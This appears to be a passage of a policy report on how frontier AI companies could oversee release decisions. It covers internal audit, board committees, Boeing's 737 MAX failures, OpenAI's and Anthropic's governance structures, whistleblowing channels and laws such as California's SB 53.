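In March 2023 Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in *Platformer* that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's responsible-AI principles. The team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. It had warned that Bing Image Creator, which generates pictures from written descriptions, could copy living artists' styles and hurt their income, and had suggested blocking artists' names from users' requests. According to employees, Microsoft launched the tool in test markets without blocking the names.

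The team had found the problem and told the people in charge of the product, so detection and escalation both worked, but it had no power over the launch. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which set rules for the whole company, and said it was still investing in the field. That may well be true, but working with the designers who have to apply the rules is a different job from writing them, and it is easier to cut because its successes are harder to see.

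Resources matter as much as formal authority. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control very capable AI. In May 2024, after the team's leaders had resigned, Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. An oversight officer who needs computing power to repeat a suspicious test could be refused in the same way, though OpenAI's team did research rather than oversight. Anthropic's policy makes its officer responsible for ensuring that the work has sufficient resources, but it does not set aside a budget that the officer controls.

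Senior safety staff have more visible influence now than the ethics owners did. For example, OpenAI's head of safety systems publicly explained the GPT-6.1 delay. But David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI five days later suggests that seniority doesn't guarantee the ability to change the organisation.

The power to block a launch would have helped the Microsoft team most. But that power is weak if the executive whose launch is at stake can dismiss the person who holds it. Evidence from banks suggests that the reporting line matters. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), which found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008. Simply having a risk committee made no difference. The Dodd-Frank Act later required risk officers at the largest banks to report directly to both the chief executive and the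 board's risk committee. An AI company could adopt the same rule and add that only the board may dismiss the officer or cut the officer's pay, so that the chief executive could not do either in response to a delayed launch.

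## Internal audit and board committees

A board can protect a risk officer from the chief executive only if it knows what is happening in the company. Most directors work part-time and learn about the company from the executives they oversee. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) points out that a head of research whose career would benefit from a launch may play down its risks, or tell directors what they want to hear. Internal auditors give the board a second source of information. The chief audit executive, who leads them, tells directors how far they can trust the risk officer's assessment of how large the risks are.

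### From the audit plan to the board

Internal auditors work from a plan, so they can start an audit without waiting for a complaint. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the planning process. The chief audit executive assesses the company's risks and proposes a schedule of audits, usually for the next 12 months, for the board to approve. Professional standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year.

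An AI company's internal audit plan could cover its models, the systems around them and how people make decisions. Auditing a model means checking, for example, whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can do. Auditing the surrounding systems means checking access controls, logs and incident response. Auditing decisions means checking whether the right people approved a release and had the right information when they did.

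Gomez and her colleagues find that audits of models give the most direct evidence about danger, but need scarce specialists and go out of date fastest. Audits of decisions cost less and stay valid longer, but can overlook how the technology works. An auditor who read only the policies of the credit agency Equifax in 2017 would have found little wrong. The company had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, yet it left known software vulnerabilities unrepaired and attackers exploited them.

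Schuett suggests assigning at least two people to each audit for two to four weeks. To audit the tests of an AI assistant, they would read the testing policy, attend the team's meetings and interview junior and senior engineers to compare what staff are supposed to do with what they actually do. They could also repeat a risk calculation, hire outsiders to attack the model, or ask an engineer to break a rule to see whether anyone notices.

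Internal audit does not depend on employees caring about the problem. An engineer who would never report a skipped test still has to produce the test log when an auditor asks for it. If a manager refuses access, the auditors can report the refusal to the board. Auditors are less likely to discover a bad result that someone has deleted, so they still need employees who will talk to them.

The chief audit executive reports the findings to the board, ideally to its audit committee, and informs senior management, which should have no power to interfere. A chief audit executive who thinks management has accepted too much risk discusses it with management first, and must take it to the board if that doesn't resolve the matter. Auditors can therefore find a problem and escalate it past the executives responsible, but they can't stop a release themselves.

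Internal auditors also have to check whether managers make the fixes they promised, since managers can accept findings without acting on them. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing an area more than once a year after a serious failure there, to confirm that the fix still works before the company changes or releases more models.

Internal audits are difficult to schedule around AI releases. Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so three releases could pass between audits. Quarterly audits would take a lot of time from the engineers and safety staff who answer the auditors' questions. Even a rapid, narrower review takes six to eight weeks. Internal audit is therefore better suited to finding faults in how a company reviews its releases than to catching a fault in an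 imminent release.

Companies also have to decide whether employees or an outside firm should do the audit. Employees can see secret material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may not trust a company that checks itself. An outside firm looks more independent, though it may also hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. As an example of outside help with limited access, they cite METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them. This protects secrets, but the reviewer may repeat any errors in the company's answers.

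Schuett acknowledges that internal audit costs money, slows decisions and works only if the auditors are able and willing to find faults. He doubts that anyone has all the AI expertise, audit experience and personal qualities the job needs. He also found little evidence for the benefits he describes, and none from AI companies. In a survey he cites, 86% of 51 experts agreed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should have an internal audit team, but the survey measured only opinion. The ratings by Gomez and colleagues are also judgements, based on professional standards and published research, because the researchers had no audited AI companies to compare.

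### What studies in other industries measured

The best evidence that good internal auditors restrain executives is *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2013), a dissertation published as a journal article in 2015. It covers 617 companies between 2000 and 2009. Ege used a survey by the Institute of Internal Auditors to score each audit team on its experience, certification, training, size and relationship with the board's audit committee, and on whether the company used it to train future managers. He then searched government enforcement actions and settled shareholder lawsuits for credible allegations that executives had deliberately broken the law, for example through accounting fraud or bribery.

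Companies with better internal audit teams had less misconduct, even after Ege adjusted for the quality of their boards, audit committees and external auditors. In the dissertation, a one standard deviation increase in the team's quality was associated with a fall in misconduct of 0.5 percentage points, from a base rate of 1.6%. In a summary for the Institute of Internal Auditors, Ege gives a fall of 2.3 points from 9.9%. The first pair of figures is for a company that is average in every other respect. The second is probably an average over all the companies, including a few very risky ones. In both cases, the relative reduction is roughly a quarter to a third.

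The auditors' competence was linked to less misconduct, but their objectivity was not. This does not fit well with the theory that internal audit is useful because it is independent of management. However, a survey can miss the difference between a formal reporting line and a real one. Ege quotes an audit committee member who said that the company's head of internal audit "technically" reported to the committee's chair, but added, "In reality, he reports to the CEO." The finding about objectivity is therefore weaker evidence than the finding about competence.

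Ege's design can show that good auditing and honest management go together, but it can't fully separate cause from effect, because honest executives may hire better auditors. Ege therefore also looked at what companies did after their misconduct came to light. These companies had started with weaker audit teams than similar companies, and then hired more experienced and better-certified auditors. This suggests that their boards expected better auditors to help, or at least wanted investors to think so.

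Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2020), in *Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?*, made a fairer comparison but used a weaker measure, managers' own reports. They compared audited business units with similar unaudited units of the same company, using a small sample of multinational companies in Germany. Managers of the audited units reported a larger fall in risk and a larger improvement in performance. Differences in culture between companies can't explain this result.

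But these managers were rating their own units. Someone who has spent weeks answering auditors' questions and fixing what they found has a motive to believe the unit is safer, even if it isn't. Auditors also tend to choose units that look risky, and some of those would have improved without an audit. In an AI company, auditors should test a product team's belief that its risk has fallen.

Neither study measured harm to customers. An AI company could produce better evidence by auditing its product teams in random order and having independent testers count serious defects.

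### When an extra checker makes things worse

Internal audit adds to the checks a company already has, but it gives little extra protection if it fails for the same reason they do. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes an extreme example from 1996, when a guidance computer on the European rocket Ariane 5 produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. The backup computer was identical, so it failed the same way a few milliseconds later, and the rocket broke up with four satellites on board.

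In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could reduce security. One reason is "common-mode error", in which a single fault defeats every layer of protection. Each new guard also brings a small chance of hiring someone working for the attackers. Another reason is "social shirking", in which people put in less effort because they think others will do the job. Sagan also warned of overcompensation, in which an organisation that feels safer takes more risks.

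In an AI company, engineers might test a model less thoroughly because the Safety Advisory Group or its equivalent will review it later, while the reviewers assume that the engineers have been thorough. An auditor who reads only the reviewers' summary adds a third approval based on the same evidence. Executives may then approve a riskier launch because three groups have checked it.

Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, describes NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that they missed the mistake partly because there were so many of them. That is plausible, but ten reviewers looking at the same drawings might have missed it too.

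Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan had identified a danger without showing how large it was. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Bunn pointed out that the result changes completely if each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of what remains, or by only 5%. The table shows the chance that at least one checker catches a problem under each assumption if the checkers otherwise work independently, calculated in the same way as for the ten employees who might report a flaw.

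| Number of checkers | Each loses 15 percentage points per added colleague | Each loses 15% of what remains | Each loses 5% of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second checker helps under all three assumptions. A third is slightly harmful under the first assumption and useful under the other two. Nobody knows which assumption is closest to the truth for an AI company, because the measurements are missing. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation and found that common-mode errors could make extra guards counterproductive and that shirking made this worse. Overcompensation alone did not make extra guards counterproductive. A simulation can show that an argument is consistent, but it can't replace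 the missing measurements.

Bunn suggested getting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a site. An AI company could plant known faults in the evidence for a release and count how many are found by different numbers of reviewers. It would have to do this without warning the reviewers, because people who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk.

The usual answer to Sagan is to make the checkers more independent. An auditor who starts from the raw test logs can find mistakes that don't appear in the reviewers' summary. Giving each checker a separate question also makes shirking easier to see, because nobody else will answer it. These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it, because auditors and engineers may share the same idea of what counts as harm, and executives can still take comfort from the number of checks. Schuett doesn't expect internal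 audit to create a serious false sense of security, because nobody would consider it a complete solution. The banks that took on riskier derivatives after appointing risk officers are a reason to be less confident.

### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Boeing had internal auditors, an audit committee and a yearly process for identifying its main risks, but none of them focused on the safety of its aeroplanes. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a program called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

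Shareholders sued Boeing's directors, and a Delaware judge allowed the main claim against the board to go ahead (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn, 2021). At that stage the judge had to rely on the shareholders' version of events, which no trial ever tested. The law firm Weil (2021) also notes that the court assumed favourable information missing from the company's documents did not exist. Directors may therefore have discussed safety more than the minutes suggest. The case later settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

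According to the ruling, the board had five committees and none was responsible for aeroplane safety. The audit committee oversaw risk in general but concentrated on finance and production. Every year, business units and risk staff contributed to a list of the company's top risks, and the internal auditors based their plan on it. The list emphasised production and finance, so the audits did too. When an audit plan relies on a company's own view of its risks, auditors may never test for the most important danger if managers leave it out.

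Three people who attended the August 2011 meeting where Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX said that no director asked how larger engines would affect safety. Some employees did raise concerns. In 2013, engineers proposed a feature that could have detected a false sensor reading, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. In 2015, an engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor could cause trouble. In summer 2018, a senior manager at the factory wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aeroplane.

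Some of these warnings reached senior executives, but the judge found no sign that any reached the board. Boeing's main internal system for safety concerns went no higher than middle managers and had no link to the board. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, did not write to the board about the first crash until a week later, in a half-page email in which he called the fleet safe and didn't mention MCAS. In December 2018 the head of compliance gave the audit committee an update that did not list product safety among the year's compliance risks.

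Boeing also had employees whose job was to find problems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety in the United States, lets some manufacturers' employees approve designs and inspect aircraft on its behalf, though the manufacturer still pays them. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a US House of Representatives committee later obtained, 39% of respondents had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Internal auditors are in a similar position whenever the managers they check can influence their pay.

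After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing created a board committee for aerospace safety. In 2021 it moved the staff who act for the regulator away from the design engineers, and a year later it gave them an ombudsperson. An expert panel then spent a year examining the company, drawing on more than 250 interviews and 4,000 pages of documents. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024), concluded that the new structure had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate against these staff, who numbered more than 1,000, through salaries and through the rankings that determine who loses work in a downturn.

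The panel also found that senior managers and other employees saw Boeing's safety culture very differently. Staff doubted that the reporting systems would protect them. The company counted how many employees had completed its safety training but didn't measure what they had learned, and product safety determined only about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022. The panel relied on expert judgement and did not measure accident risk, so it could not show how much safer the changes had made Boeing's aircraft. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

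Boeing had fixed its most obvious gap by creating a safety committee, but it had not convinced its staff that they could speak up safely. An AI company that wants independent auditors would have to protect their pay and jobs as well as their access to the board.

### What OpenAI's directors were not told

OpenAI's board had more power over its chief executive than most boards do, because the company belonged to a nonprofit whose directors had no fiduciary duty to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

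Helen Toner, one of those directors, explained the decision on a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had given them inaccurate information several times about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not know how well these were working. Altman said he disagreed significantly with her recollection.

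An episode in Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* shows how an internal auditor might have helped OpenAI's board. According to Hagey, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one. Internal auditors routinely check approvals against records, but at OpenAI this check depended on Toner, a part-time director, deciding to make it.

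The independent directors' other evidence also depended on two senior executives choosing to share what they knew. Ilya Sutskever, a director and the company's chief scientist, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo in a form that would disappear because he was afraid it would leak.

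WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI's next board hired to investigate, concluded that a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, had led to the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Bret Taylor, the new chair, cited the findings in reply to Toner. But the two accounts are compatible, because directors can lose confidence in what they hear about safety without knowing of any particular dangerous product.

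The board failed to make the dismissal last because employees and investors had a great deal to lose, and the directors had not prepared them or explained the decision in detail. The legal right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board less power when the staff can leave with him. The board's information was also poor, though that was not why the dismissal failed. An auditor's report might have given the board a stronger case, but it is hard to say whether that would have persuaded employees whose shares were about to lose value.

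### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. Altman left the committee in September, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The company said its leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations of major models, and that the committee could delay a release until its concerns were addressed.

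The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business and reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The committee remained part of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of the business. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the release falls within the company's own risk thresholds. Kolter does not sit on the board of the business, but he may attend its meetings and see the safety information it receives.

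Formally, the committee limits the chief executive's control over release reviews because its members answer to the foundation's board. But Altman and several other directors have served on both the foundation's board and the company's. A director on both boards who wanted to keep the committee's demands modest would therefore have a say in who serves on it.

A bigger weakness is how the committee gets its information. It can demand any information it wants, but it relies mostly on briefings from the people whose work it oversees, and OpenAI has not publicly described a team of auditors who check those briefings. Like Toner, the committee's members have to know what to ask for. If OpenAI's testers stopped looking for a problem, the committee would probably hear that the tests had found nothing.

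It is also unclear whether the committee has ever used its strongest power, which is to request delays until the company meets certain conditions. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could do this, but declined to say whether it had, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may have played a part in delaying GPT-6.1 in 2026, but reports attribute that decision to poor test results and researchers' concerns. If a committee never stops a release, it may be ineffective, or executives may be fixing problems beforehand because they know it could stop one. The company could help outsiders tell which is true by publishing how often the committee asks for changes, without revealing what they are.

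### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave partial control of its board to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and may not directly own its shares. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it had five trustees, who served one-year terms and chose their own successors. Investors and executives therefore couldn't simply replace a trustee they disagreed with. The trust appointed Jay Kreps, a technology executive, to the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

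Under Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, dated 26 October 2026, the trust can elect a majority of the board. Fortune reported that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing those votes. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

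The power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to elect directors protects the company from shareholders who might want faster launches, but it also leaves shareholders who think Anthropic is being reckless with very little recourse. The trust is the main check on the founders. It can't stop a release itself, but it can elect directors who might do so or might dismiss the chief executive. That takes time, and a harmful model could reach millions of people before the next board meeting.

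The trust also gets most of its information from the company, and the trustees usually learn of decisions about Risk Reports after they are made. In some cases the trustees can trigger an outside review, and so get a second opinion without the chief executive's consent. That power would have been useful to OpenAI's directors in 2023. But the trustees first have to recognise that something important is missing from the public report, and they may not, because they have other full-time jobs.

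The trust's independence could also change. The original design let a large enough majority of shareholders alter the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Under the 2026 structure, those powers have no end date but can still be amended. The trust's ability to withstand a serious dispute with the founders depends on who must consent to an amendment and on whether employees would accept the directors' decision, unlike OpenAI's employees in 2023.

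## Channels for raising concerns

Directors and auditors would learn more if employees could reach them without going through an executive. Reporting channels exist for this purpose, but they help only if employees use them. Even then, a report has to pass through several steps, and the company can lose it at any of them.

### How a concern moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is detailed enough to trace a report from start to finish. OpenAI prefers staff to raise AI safety concerns in ordinary work discussions first, because judging them takes a lot of context. That makes sense for a disagreement about a test, but if a manager has left a bad result out of the evidence for a release, it sends the tester who noticed back to that manager. The tester can instead go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports at any hour and, according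 to OpenAI (2026), has existed since April 2024.

Compliance can write back through the line without learning who the tester is, and OpenAI promises that it can't recover the sender's identity from metadata. The content of the report may still reveal who the tester is, because the manager can guess if only three people saw the result. Leaving out details protects the tester better, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague.

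Compliance then triages the report, and its most important choice is whether to treat it as misconduct or as an "AI Safety Concern". For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest, and an investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved. The tester should get an update within 30 days.

OpenAI handles AI safety concerns through a lighter process. Compliance and subject experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If so, the matter can end there. If not, Compliance can take it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this is "not considered a formal investigation" and sets no deadline for it. It treats deliberate breaches of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but it also lists noncompliance with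 the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, so the tester's report could be handled as either. If Compliance sees the missing result as a judgement call, nobody may ever check the test logs.

Reports that pass triage can still fail when the company decides how to respond. In misconduct cases, the investigator discusses the findings with HR or similar colleagues and then agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager". In safety cases, the channel passes on information but gives Compliance no power to delay a release. The tester then learns that the review is over, but confidentiality may prevent Compliance from explaining the result. The tester may therefore be unable to tell whether the problem was fixed or ignored, which encourages the belief that speaking up is useless.

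OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, and may contact the person who reported a concern 30 to 45 days after some kinds of investigation to ask whether they have faced any. A poor performance review or a smaller share award could easily come later than that. Retaliation is also hard to prove. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI dismissed an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026 after she had opposed a planned erotica feature. The company cited sexual discrimination, an allegation she denied. Neither outsiders nor colleagues considering objections of their own can tell whether her opposition played any part.

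### What the other companies offer

The Future of Life Institute scores whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items taken mainly from international standards and EU law. It counts missing information as zero. The table compares the institute's July 2026 scores with those in its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| Company | Late 2025 | July 2026 | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
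| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | A policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | Google's code of conduct |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | A general policy that includes AI safety |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | A code of conduct and a harassment policy |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | A short statement about protection |

Small differences between these scores mean little. OpenAI received zero for two-way anonymous communication even though its policy promises it, and full marks for deadlines that it applies only to misconduct.

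Anthropic received full marks for provisions specific to AI, such as protecting staff who report that the company has deceived outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels: an emergency system for harmful uses, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The published rules cover only the anonymous channel. AIWI notes that these rules are not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct under rules it had not published. An engineer worried that a product gives slightly wrong medical doses would probably have to use another route.

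The Responsible Scaling Officer receives these breach reports, so a complaint about a decision could go to the person who approved it. The institute gave Anthropic a score of zero for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, and found no deadlines for acknowledging reports or giving feedback.

Google DeepMind's score depends heavily on what the company told the institute in a survey, most of which outsiders can't check. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems that put Google in the bottom three. Meta's score also rose largely because it answered the survey. Meta is still developing its procedure for catastrophic AI risks, under which reports would go to an internal governance body, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. These recipients can act on a warning, but they may also have approved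 the product. Meta scored zero on whether it exempts safety concerns from non-disparagement agreements. Under one such agreement, the former director Sarah Wynn-Williams faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

xAI answered the 2025 survey but not the 2026 one. In the answers published by the Future of Life Institute, it listed only violations of law as explicitly covered concerns. An engineer who thinks a legal feature is dangerous would apparently have no protection. xAI accepted anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity, and it protected outside reports only if they went to a regulator.

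The institute cites Microsoft, which isn't among the nine companies in the index, as an example of a large company that publishes yearly whistleblowing statistics. Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, staff can report concerns about AI through the company's general channels, anonymously if they choose.

None of the nine companies scored above zero for measuring whether its reporting system works. AIWI wants them to publish how many reports they receive, what happens to those reports, and how many of the people who made them later leave the company. It cites a Dutch study of 70 companies, 54% of which published some statistics of this kind. AI companies could publish such statistics without revealing trade secrets, although a very small company might have to combine several years of data to avoid identifying anyone.

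### What hotline records show

The largest study of internal channels, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. The records came from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems. American law has required public companies to have a channel for accounting complaints since 2002, so the study compared how much companies used their channels rather than whether they had one. It measured use by the number of reports, how much information they contained and how often managers looked at them.

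Companies that received more internal reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an earlier version of the research, which gave figures for lawsuits. The table shows the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the channel.

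| Period afterwards | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

A high number of reports can therefore be a good sign. Every large company has problems, and the number of reports depends both on how many there are and on how willing employees are to mention them. The researchers found that companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits, which suggests that managers were hearing about problems early enough to fix some of them. They also found no sign that greater use of internal channels led to more reports to regulators, as executives sometimes fear.

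But this doesn't prove that the channel prevented the lawsuits. Managers who listen to employees probably receive more reports and also treat people better, so their companies would face fewer lawsuits even without a hotline. In the earlier version, companies with weaker governance and more signs of manipulated earnings used their channels less, which fits this explanation.

Most of the reports were also about subjects other than dangerous products. About 55% concerned human resources issues such as harassment and discrimination, 16% business integrity, 12% misuse of company assets and 8% workplace safety. Accounting, the subject for which the law required the channels, made up less than 1%. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) gives a record median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees for 2025. At that rate, a company with 5,000 employees would get about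 83 reports a year. With the same mix of subjects, around 45 would be about human resources and seven about workplace safety. A busy, well-run channel could therefore bring in almost no reports about the company's AI models.

*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) comes closer to showing an effect on conduct. It found that companies facing whistleblowing allegations reduced their financial misreporting, compared with similar companies, for at least two years. But those cases came from government files. Fear of a regulator may have changed the companies' behaviour more than the employee's information did, and an internal hotline doesn't create that fear.

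Some evidence also suggests that a reporting channel can do harm. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on companies that punish misconduct only mildly and hesitantly, which its authors consider typical. They also warn that a reporting system can make a company look compliant when misconduct is common. A laboratory game leaves out careers and friendships, so it can't show how often such harm occurs in real companies. The result fits the earlier calculation, in which reports achieved little because management rarely acted on them.

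### Shane Jones and other public cases

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, tested AI image generators in his spare time. On 1 December 2023 he told Microsoft that he had found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's Copilot Designer. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI. Two weeks later, dissatisfied with the response, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. Microsoft's legal department told him to delete the letter, and he did.

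In January 2024 Jones wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington state. Microsoft and OpenAI replied publicly that they had looked into his technique and that it did not bypass their safety filters.

In March 2024 Hayden Field of CNBC reported that Jones had made a broader complaint in letters to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. He said that Copilot Designer produced violent and sexualised pictures even when the user hadn't asked for them. For example, a request that mentioned only a car accident could produce a picture of a sexualised woman beside the wreck. He had urged Microsoft for months to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to add a warning and change the app's rating from suitable for everyone. He also asked the board for an independent review of how Microsoft handled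 reports of AI incidents.

Microsoft replied that it appreciated his testing, had strong internal reporting channels and encouraged employees to use them. It also said it had arranged meetings for him with product leaders and its Office of Responsible AI. Within days of the CNBC report, Microsoft blocked several of the requests he had highlighted, though CNBC could still get violent pictures with other requests. AIWI records that the product stayed on the market and that Microsoft updated some of its safety features.

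Jones cared, spoke up repeatedly and reached people with authority, so detection and escalation worked, and the dispute was about what action to take. Microsoft may well have been right about the first flaw, and a company has to be able to reject a report. But the quickest visible change came after a journalist called, so other employees learn that going to the press works better than using the hotline.

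His case is one of six named ones that AIWI published in 2026, along with 16 anonymous ones. All six people tried internal channels before going outside the company, and in each case the company changed something afterwards. The personal consequences varied a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares, 85% of his family's wealth, by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but remained out of work.

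The anonymous insiders went to journalists. Six of the 16 cases concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. In one OpenAI case, security staff reportedly used a special version of ChatGPT, with access to employees' internal messages and email, to work out who could have leaked information to the press. The search was for leakers rather than users of the Integrity Line, but it may still make employees less likely to trust the company's promise of anonymity.

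These cases, like other publicly known ones, are not typical. AIWI chose the 22 from more than 70 that it reviewed, used public sources and did not ask the companies for comment. Cases in which an employee gives up after one unanswered email rarely become public, so employees can't judge how likely their own report is to succeed from the finding that every named case led to some change.

### What the law protects

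AIWI warns that a company's policy usually gives American employees no right they can enforce in court, because most can be dismissed at will. It cites research by Kohn and others in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people try their employer first, so this figure isn't evidence that reporting internally is more dangerous than going to a regulator. But a law covering only outside reports would fail to protect most of the people who need it.

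California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, protects both internal and external reporting. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a violation of the act or a catastrophic risk that puts the public in specific and substantial danger. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or risk exists. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

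The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and update the person who made a report every month on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but not share a report with anyone it accuses. Boeing's main internal system for safety concerns had no such reporting line to the board. According to the Future of Life Institute, Illinois's SB 315 has matching rules on retaliation, the anonymous channel and monthly updates.

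SB 53 has a narrow scope, however. It covers only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who happens to discover a dangerous result may not qualify, and neither does a contractor. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that California's governor had vetoed an earlier bill that defined employees more broadly and set a lower threshold for protected information. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. Most harm from an ordinary AI assistant would fall well short of that.

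The European Union protects more people. Its 2019 whistleblowing directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. OpenAI's policy reflects the directive in an appendix for EU staff, which extends protection to former employees, job applicants, suppliers and shareholders. The appendix also notes that the law may protect someone who goes to the press if earlier reports led to no action, the danger is imminent, or an official report would risk retaliation. The EU opened a secure tool for reporting breaches of its AI Act in November 2025, and the directive's protection was due to cover such reports explicitly from August 2026.

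The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some support from both parties, but Transformer judged its chances poor in the short term, and AIWI still described it as a proposal in 2026. Iskander Haykel of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that conventional whistleblower laws are also poorly suited to some AI risks. They protect people who report that a company has broken a rule, but an engineer may be worried about something no rule yet forbids.

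### Channels for people who would rather not speak

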